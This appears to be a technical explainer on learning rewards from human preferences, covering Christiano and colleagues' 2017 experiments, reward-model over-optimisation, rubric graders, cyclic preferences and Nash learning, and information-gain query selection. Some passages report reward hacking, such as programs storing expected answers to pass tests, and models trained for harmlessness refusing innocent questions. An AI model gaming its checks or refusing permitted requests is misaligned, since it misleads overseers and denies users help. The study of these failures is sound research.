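The reward-model procedure was in use before it was applied to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the learner. Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task. While they worked, the policy kept training, and the reward model kept training on the labels collected so far.

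On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the learner close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a simulated rater who never made mistakes, it did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes the task easier to learn. On most tasks, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. For a four-legged robot, human labels were more useful than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

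Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. On most games human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With simulated labels the learner matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human labels it couldn't finish the first level of Q*bert, where short clips are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, however, the learner did better with human labels than the same kind of algorithm did with the true reward. The algorithm trained on the true reward rarely overtook another car by chance, while the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

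The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. This is the clearest case for using comparisons, since a reward for a backflip seems very hard to write.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose informative queries. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Each model predicted the winner of every pair, and the raters saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In tests with 700 simulated labels on each robotics task and 5,500 on each Atari game, choosing pairs this way gave worse results than random choice on some tasks.

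They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of their answers instead. Reward models' predictions can differ on a pair that has little to do with how to act well. The simulated rater also made no errors, so the test doesn't show whether people find the selected pairs harder to judge.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the Bradley–Terry model to allow for carelessness by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that the rater picks the worse option then never falls below 5%, so one careless answer about an obvious pair can't distort the reward model much.

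### What a comparison measures and what a score measures

For language models, the main alternative to preferences is a checkable reward. A program runs the model's code against tests, or checks its final answer to a maths problem against the known answer, and returns 1 or 0. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no reward model, but the training loop is otherwise much the same.

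A comparison records which response someone prefers, and that preference can be based on anything, including tone and clarity. A test records whether a response meets a specification, so it doesn't detect that an explanation is condescending, though a rater may not notice that a program fails on empty input. If two proofs are wrong, giving each a score of 0 shows this, whereas a rater asked to choose between them will pick one. That choice may be useful if one proof is nearly right, but it may also reward better writing.

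Scores lose some of this advantage during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for checkable rewards, generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. So it too ignores any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. If every response fails, the differences are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

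Comparisons are sometimes easier to learn from than exact scores. Christiano and colleagues fitted some reward models to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where rewards varied widely in size and so were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where rewards were clipped to a narrow range, neither signal was consistently better.

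### The cost of a label

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little.

This no longer holds when raters have to read long text. In the study of marked passages, raters who compared long responses took an average of 419 seconds per choice. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take about 11,600 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. A reward model limits the number of comparisons needed. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

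A test may take skill to write, but running it again takes only computing time. AI graders cost more to use than tests but less than people. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, measured what it costs to have an AI model grade answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B. At these rates, grading the 96,000 responses in the paper's example training run would cost about $12,800 with Opus or $43 with Gemma.

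### Why the policy needs fresh comparisons

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the responses that raters compared, whereas a unit test applies the same rule to any program.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early labels had captured only part of the true reward. Normally, they collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy and the rest from later ones.

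The original DPO trains on a fixed set of labels, often from a public dataset whose responses came from a different model. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy is close to the data. Later versions collect new labels as the policy changes, and some add an exploration bonus for uncertain responses.

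Fresh comparisons can also be harder to make. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a weak model, but only about 65% of the time when both came from a single trained policy. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95%, which means much of the disagreement did not come from fixed differences in taste. Labels that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the reward model.

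### Over-optimising a reward model

Even a reward model trained on fresh data makes errors, and training pushes the policy towards responses with high predicted reward, including those whose reward the model overestimates. Beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

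In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for example, policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals a positive reward, while another reward model, not used in training, gave them a negative one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a simulation. A large reward model stood in for the human raters, so its score counted as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against them, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

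best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers fitted the formula using values of N up to 1,000 and tested its predictions up to 60,000.

For the true reward to fall, the prediction errors must get worse, or change in kind, as the policy moves to unusual responses. Simple noise would only make the predictions too optimistic. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward 1 above average, so higher scores are still better.

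More labels and larger reward models both helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels gave a substantial improvement, but going over the same labels four times gave none. The true reward at a given KL divergence was no higher with a KL penalty than without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

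How much more optimisation do extra labels allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner can do no better than pick the best suitable one among them. The best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. When p is 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

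The simplified case may be too pessimistic, because real responses resemble each other and a label on one should provide information about others. But experiments with a simulated rater gave similar results. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the policy's highest true reward grew roughly as √(ln M). ln M fitted nearly as well, while M and √M fitted far worse.

These results suggest allowing a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the exact amount doesn't carry over from one method to another. The proof also assumes that the pairs are fixed without knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't show how much a learner could gain by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

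Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods get worse after a certain point, and that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits their win rates.

A checkable reward avoids errors of this kind because nobody has to estimate it. It can still differ from what the developer wants, for example when a program passes weak tests by storing the expected answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) points out that a model trained on raters' choices also has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that testing it with the same raters wouldn't reveal this.

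### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports favour checking answers with a program where possible. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with rules that checked its answers and their format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's reason for avoiding a neural reward model, that it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. *K2-Think* (2025) used nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and cited the cost and complexity of RLHF. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says a reward model would only have added noise, because every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning stage had an unambiguous automatic check.

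For the many requests that have no such check, developers increasingly have an AI model grade each response against a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the rubric's criteria into essential, important and optional items, plus pitfalls to avoid. For medical answers, Plesner and colleagues calculate the reward by dividing the total weight of the criteria that a response meets by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −4 for a wrong dose. A response that names the interaction but gets the dose wrong scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

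Rubrics and checkable rewards can be used together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats a checkable reward as a rubric in which a program can verify every item, so tasks with checkable rewards and tasks graded by rubrics fit in one training loop. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

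*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a change in practice at a large laboratory. According to the report, DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has stopped using reward models that output a single number and need extensive human labelling. Instead, the model being trained also grades responses, reasoning about each one with the help of a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek still uses human annotations, but only "a minimal set". It trains separate specialist models this way, then trains the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them.

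The choice of AI grader matters, though a more accurate one isn't always better for training. Plesner and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with different graders. Training with a grader that often disagreed with stronger models gave poor results and left the smallest model well below its starting level. An 8-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers also got worse, even though its grades agreed fairly well with those of the stronger graders. Models trained with the cheap Gemma 4 26B as grader scored, on average, within about one point of those trained with the best grader tested, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 100. AI models also judged the final results, so any bias they share with the graders would go unnoticed.

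A good grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. This happened even with a stronger grader during training.

Human comparisons remain useful where quality is a matter of judgment and nobody has written down the criteria. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with how agents that operate computers can repair harm they have already done. The researchers collected 1,130 human preferences between recovery plans and trained a small reward model on them in under half an hour on a single graphics processor. Comparisons can also help to produce written criteria, or rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has an AI model propose five rubrics for each labelled pair, then checks whether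 a judge using the rubric chooses the option labelled as better.

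## Setting a goal when preferences form cycles

Maximizing expected reward makes sense only if some reward function fits the preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences are transitive, and therefore contain no cycles.

One person's choices can cycle when several criteria matter. Suppose someone compares three walking robots and always picks the one that is better on two of three criteria:

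| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Stability | C | A | B |

A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, trace this rule to a 1954 paper by May. The same table produces a cycle if each row is a different person's ranking. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can arise whenever a developer pools labels from people who disagree.

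Preferences between policies can form a cycle even when preferences between outcomes don't. Suppose one policy produces outcomes worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. A rater who always prefers the higher number picks the first policy over the second in five of the nine possible pairings, and likewise the second over the third and the third over the first. All three policies have an expected reward of 5.

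### Four definitions of a winner

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. They prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. No response here is a Condorcet winner, because each loses to one of the others. A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of other options. Each response beats one other, so all three tie.

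The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating another option. A's Borda score is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60, B's is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35 and C's is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. A wins, even though 70% of raters prefer C to A.

The von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options, such that no option beats the random choice more than half the time. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Compared with an even contest, A gains 0.4 against B and loses 0.2 against C, so it breaks even against the random choice when 0.4b = 0.2c. B breaks even when 0.4a = 0.1c. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. C then breaks even too. A, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share, and C gets the largest because it is the only option that beats A.

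A von Neumann winner always exists, and it is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Wang and colleagues note that it is the only solution that satisfies two consistency conditions from voting theory. One implies that adding a copy of an option leaves the other options' shares unchanged. Borda scores lack this property. If we add a copy of A to the example, A's score falls to (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.57 and C's rises to (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.4)/3 = 0.60, so C wins. This weakness could matter in practice because language models often produce near-copies of the same answer.

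The von Neumann winner is also awkward, because it gives B to two users in seven even though nine out of ten raters prefer A to B.

### How the choice of queries changes the fitted reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each preference equal the difference in reward between the two options. These differences add up to zero around any cycle, since (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.85, which add up to 3.45.

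Preferences can fail the test without being cyclic. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 60% of the time, the order is clear, but the first two rates imply that raters should prefer A to C 69% of the time.

Software will fit a reward anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. Changing the queries therefore changes the fitted reward, even with unlimited labels. Fixing B's reward at zero, the cycle above gives:

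| Queries | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.69 | 0 | 0.55 | A |
| C–A twice as often as each other pair | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 | C |
| B–C and C–A only | −1.25 | 0 | −0.41 | B |

When every pair is queried equally often, the rewards follow the Borda order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this result for labels pooled from raters with hidden differences. C overtakes A once the C–A pair gets more than 1.25 times as many queries as each of the other pairs. In the last row, the model fits both observed pairs perfectly, so the developer could not detect a cycle from the labels.

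If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a method's choice of which pairs to query affects only how quickly the learner finds the reward. If the model is wrong, that choice can also change which response counts as best. A developer can correct for uneven querying by giving less weight to labels from frequently queried pairs, but reweighting can't make up for pairs that nobody compared.

The problem also arises even when no one deliberately selects the pairs, because language models are often trained on pairs drawn from the current policy, so the mix of pairs changes during training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, some change in the sampling policy changes the fitted reward.

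### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which judges the two responses together. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appeared. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

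Pairwise preferences define a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to produce the preferred response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The von Neumann winner is the policy that both players use in such an equilibrium.

Adding a KL penalty for each player makes the equilibrium unique. For a given prompt, it satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y preferred to π*) / β) / Z

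This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the reward of y replaced by its chance of beating a response from π*. The unknown policy π* now appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to approach it step by step. The formula also keeps every probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* to prove that greedy sampling has logarithmic regret.

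In self-play, the policy competes against itself and raises the probability of responses that win more often than average. If the responses in the example start with equal probabilities, A gains first because it has the highest win rate. A's growth helps C, which beats A, and C's growth then helps B, which beats C. Without further precautions, the policy can keep circling the equilibrium. The average of all the policies from training does converge, but using it may require storing many copies of a large language model.

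Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the current policy improves against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β at 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, not neural networks.

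A policy that wins more comparisons can earn less reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and a policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two in the ratio 2:1 earns an expected reward of 0.73. Always giving the third earns 0.69, but it beats the mixture with probability 50/99, just over half. A KL penalty can create the same conflict because it also limits which mixtures are worth using.

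*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how well different goals serve users. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each utility gap by a constant k before applying the logistic function, so a higher k means more consistent choices. The paper divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method achieves, and takes the worst case over all populations. With one comparison per user and k at 5, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. This limit grows roughly as k/2, and Nash learning matches it. The worst-case ratio for a Bradley–Terry reward is at least about k, and with a limit on KL divergence it can grow exponentially in k. These ratios describe the least favourable population, so they don't show how much the two methods would differ for real users.

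### Self-play results for language models

Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons. Plain self-play won 49%, and a policy trained only to beat the reference policy won 15%. They caution that the comparison isn't a fair test of the two goals, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

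*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) used a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 prompts. The trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) independently reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization in a form that is far from the theory. In each of three rounds, the model being trained generates several responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o rates them along with a response of its own. The algorithm then trains the model with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings are far enough apart. The adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

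Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this practical version is a form of repeated DPO and loses the guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium. It also relies on a separate rating for each response, and one set of ratings can't contain a cycle, so the improvement is poor evidence that cycles matter. Leaving out GPT-4o's responses, or the reuse of pairs from earlier rounds, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, so the choice of training data accounts for much of the gain. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge, so the judging may favour models trained on its ratings. Tsai and colleagues also cite a similar Llama model that reached 44.7% on the public leaderboard with SimPO, a method that assumes a scalar reward. That result used a different judge and opponent, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

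### Cycles in tasks with many steps

Wang and colleagues extend the game to tasks with many steps by giving each player an independent copy of the task. Neither player sees the other. At the end, the first player receives a reward equal to the probability that a rater prefers its trajectory to the second player's, and the second player receives one minus that probability. Any equilibrium policy of this game is a von Neumann winner of the original task.

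The game is easier to solve if raters look only at the final state, such as where a robot ends up. Each player can then run a standard algorithm for learning when an adversary changes the rewards from run to run. After each pair of runs, a rater compares the final states, and the algorithm that reached the preferred one receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. If the algorithm's regret over K runs is at most b√K, then 16b²/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of a von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues need a more specialised algorithm when preferences depend on whole trajectories.

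Colaço Carr and colleagues study tasks that go on indefinitely. In their setting, the Markov decision contest, preferences are between two moments of behaviour, each consisting of a state and an action. One policy beats another if moments under the first are preferred, on average, to moments under the second. They prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, not the history, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

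They also show that a computer can find this policy exactly in a reasonable time. A standard method would list every deterministic policy, and a task with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million. Their linear program is written in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and has only 51 variables and 91 constraints for the same task.

For larger tasks, the paper proposes Hedged Policy Iteration, which scores each moment by how preferable that moment is to a typical one under the current policy. It treats these scores as rewards, estimates the long-term value of each action and shifts probability towards the better ones. The paper compares it with an earlier self-play method on 13 simulated robot tasks lasting up to 2,048 steps. On 12 of them, the confidence interval for its learning efficiency was above the older method's or overlapped with it. Overlapping intervals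 are compatible with no difference, so this count supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the new method is significantly more efficient.

Only two of the 13 tasks had cyclic preferences, and formulas supplied the preferences in all 13. One of the two used the two-out-of-three rule on a walking robot, where the best policy divides its time equally among three kinds of behaviour. Comparisons of single moments can't express a judgment that depends on the order of events in a run.

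### Letting raters call two options incomparable

A rater who must choose between a fast car and a safe one may use a rule that produces cyclic preferences. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the rater decline to choose. The rater can give four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Christiano and colleagues had discarded pairs that raters couldn't compare.

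The model gives each trajectory a separate reward for each objective. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. For "first better" the score is half the sum of the reward gaps, and for "second better" it is minus that amount. "Equal" has a constant score, while the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the gaps. With two objectives and simple values for the constants, the model predicts:

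| Gap in speed, gap in safety | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3, −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

A single reward that adds speed and safety would give equal scores to the two options in each of the last two rows. The extra answer shows that the objectives conflict.

The labels always determine the sum of the objectives up to a constant. With two objectives, they also determine the individual rewards, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the labels equally well. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with the behaviour they require has a convex loss, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

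Even perfectly fitted rewards don't determine a single policy, though they can identify policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one objective without making another worse. With two objectives, a policy that is best for some positive weighting of the learned rewards is also Pareto optimal for the true ones. With three objectives, this guarantee is only approximate when the weights are far from equal. Someone still has to decide how much speed to trade for safety, which was one of the original difficulties with writing a reward.

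### Whether to keep a scalar reward

The Bradley–Terry model and many similar ones imply that if a rater usually prefers A to B and B to C, the rater is at least as likely to prefer A to C as to make either of the other two choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on choices made by language models. For every combination of model and dataset, the violations were larger than sampling noise could explain, which is direct evidence against the Bradley–Terry model for AI feedback. For people, Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which individual preferences were intransitive, while Munos and colleagues say only that the question has long been studied. Condorcet's paradox shows that pooled labels can form cycles even if each person's preferences are transitive, but not how often this happens.

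A scalar reward can be useful even if it doesn't represent preferences exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. A reward also extends a few labels to many pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, it predicts that A beats C without another query, whereas a general preference model has to learn such regularities from data. Scoring ten responses takes ten runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair of them takes 45 runs of a preference model.

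*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) offers a compromise by separating preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. It also describes an earlier model that represents each response by a short list of numbers instead of one. This model allows cycles, and the computation it needs still grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

Developers can also build data that a scalar reward fits exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens when the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing a response and the weak model's. This is a sound measure of quality only if people like what distinguishes the strong model's responses from the weak model's.

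The right goal depends on why the labels cycle. If users want different things, a single reward hides the disagreement. But *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that labels can also cycle because raters read some pairs closely and skim others, even when a single reward explains all their considered judgments. A flexible preference model would then reproduce the effects of skimming, and a Bradley–Terry fit could reverse the ranking that careful raters would give. Distinguishing these explanations from the labels alone requires further assumptions. Asking the same raters to judge some of the cyclic pairs again, with more time, would help.

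## Choosing the pair that gives the most information

When only the number of labels matters, the learner can choose the pair expected to give the most information, regardless of how good the options are. This expected information can be calculated with information theory before anyone compares the pair.

### Expected information gain

The learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each reward function that might be the true one. After each label, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the reward function gave to the rater's answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. Entropy measures how uncertain they are:

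H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely reward functions have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a query is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(θ) − average over answers y of H(θ | y)

where θ is the unknown reward function. Using this formula directly is slow, because the learner has to work out a new posterior for both possible answers to every pair it considers. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by turning the formula around. The gain is the average of log₂(p(θ | y) / p(θ)), and by Bayes' rule that ratio equals p(y | θ) / p(y). Substituting gives

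gain = H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward function, because the rater's judgment is noisy. The gain is therefore large when the learner can't predict the answer but each plausible reward function makes one answer very likely. Both terms depend only on the probabilities of the two answers, which are easy to compute.

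Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each predicts how often A will beat B:

| Predictions for A | Average | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy under each reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.53 |
| 95% and 90% | 92.5% | 0.3843 | 0.3777 | 0.007 |

For the second pair, either answer raises the probability of one reward function from 50% to 90%. For the third, a win for A raises the probability of the first reward function only to 51%. A win for B lowers it to 33%, but happens only 7.5% of the time.

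A pairwise comparison gives at most 1 bit of information. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes about 10 bits, which requires at least 19 comparisons if each gives 0.53 bits, or about 1,500 if each gives 0.007 bits.

### Rules that use only the average prediction

Plain uncertainty sampling selects the pair whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%. It gives the first two pairs in the table the same score, although a million answers about the first pair would not help the learner decide between the two reward functions.

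Volume removal, a rule from robotics, has the same flaw. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, compare it with information gain. After an answer, but before rescaling, the probabilities of the reward functions add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If p is the average prediction for A, a win for A removes 1 − p and a win for B removes p, so the expected amount is

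p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This score is 0.5 for the first two pairs and 0.14 for the third. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical trajectories get the highest possible score, so a robot that follows the rule may show someone the same movement twice.

Counting votes can also overrate a pair. If half of the plausible reward functions give A a 51% chance of being preferred and the other half give B a 51% chance, the vote is split as evenly as for the second pair, but the answer gives almost no information.

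The variance of the predicted probability separates the three pairs, at 0, 0.16 and 0.0006, but it can rank pairs differently from information gain. If two reward functions predict 55% and 45%, the variance is 0.0025 and the gain is 0.007 bits. If they predict 99% and 90%, the variance is lower, at 0.0020, but the gain is higher, at 0.032 bits. An unexpected answer to this second pair is ten times as likely under one reward function as under the other, so it would be strong evidence. But it may also be a careless mistake. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the gain from this pair falls to 0.014 bits.

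Houlsby and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with information gain on artificial data containing a cluster of noisy points, and uncertainty sampling did badly. On many real datasets the two methods did equally well, which suggests that those datasets contained little noise. Human preferences are noisier, since people often change their answers when asked again.

### The query procedure

A learner that uses information gain repeats these steps:

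1. Approximate the posterior over reward functions.
2. Generate candidate pairs.
3. Calculate the score of each pair.
4. Choose a batch of pairs that are informative and differ from one another.
5. Ask the raters.
6. Update the posterior with the labels.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody can list every possible reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, the learner can instead sample plausible sets of weights. Bıyık and colleagues sampled 100 sets in their 2019 conference paper, *Asking Easy Questions*.

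A Gaussian process is more flexible. It assumes that similar options have similar rewards, and estimates the reward, with a margin of uncertainty, for every option, including those nobody has compared. When the data are comparisons, the exact posterior is intractable, so developers use the Laplace approximation or a similar method. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable reward function and puts a bell curve around it. The curve is narrower when small changes to the reward function make the labels much less probable. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) applies this approximation to the last layer of a neural network and treats the output of the earlier layers as fixed features.

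Two other methods suit neural networks. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the labels. Dropout uses one model but switches off random parts of it at each prediction, so repeated predictions vary. Both methods use the spread of the predictions in place of the posterior.

If the posterior for a reward gap is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, Houlsby and colleagues' formula gives the gain directly:

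gain ≈ h(Φ(m / √(1 + s²))) − C / √(s² + C²) × exp(−m² / (2(s² + C²)))

Here h is the entropy of a two-way answer, C is about 1.04 and Φ is the normal link function, scaled so that a gap of 1 gives an 84% chance of winning. For example:

| Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Chance that A wins | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 | 91% | 0.25 |
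| 3 | 0.2 | 99.8% | below 0.001 |

The first pair is a near-tie, and the learner already predicts this with confidence. The second may have a clear winner, but the learner can't yet predict which option it will be. The answer in the last row is already predictable, which is another case of saturation.

The choice of approximation affects how much information the selected queries give. On a dataset of cancer cases, Houlsby and colleagues compared the queries selected under each approximation with the best query available, which they found by extensive simulation. The Laplace approximation lost about 42% of the available information and a more accurate bell-curve method lost 7.5%, while the formula itself lost less than 1%. This was a classification task, so the losses may differ for pairwise comparisons.

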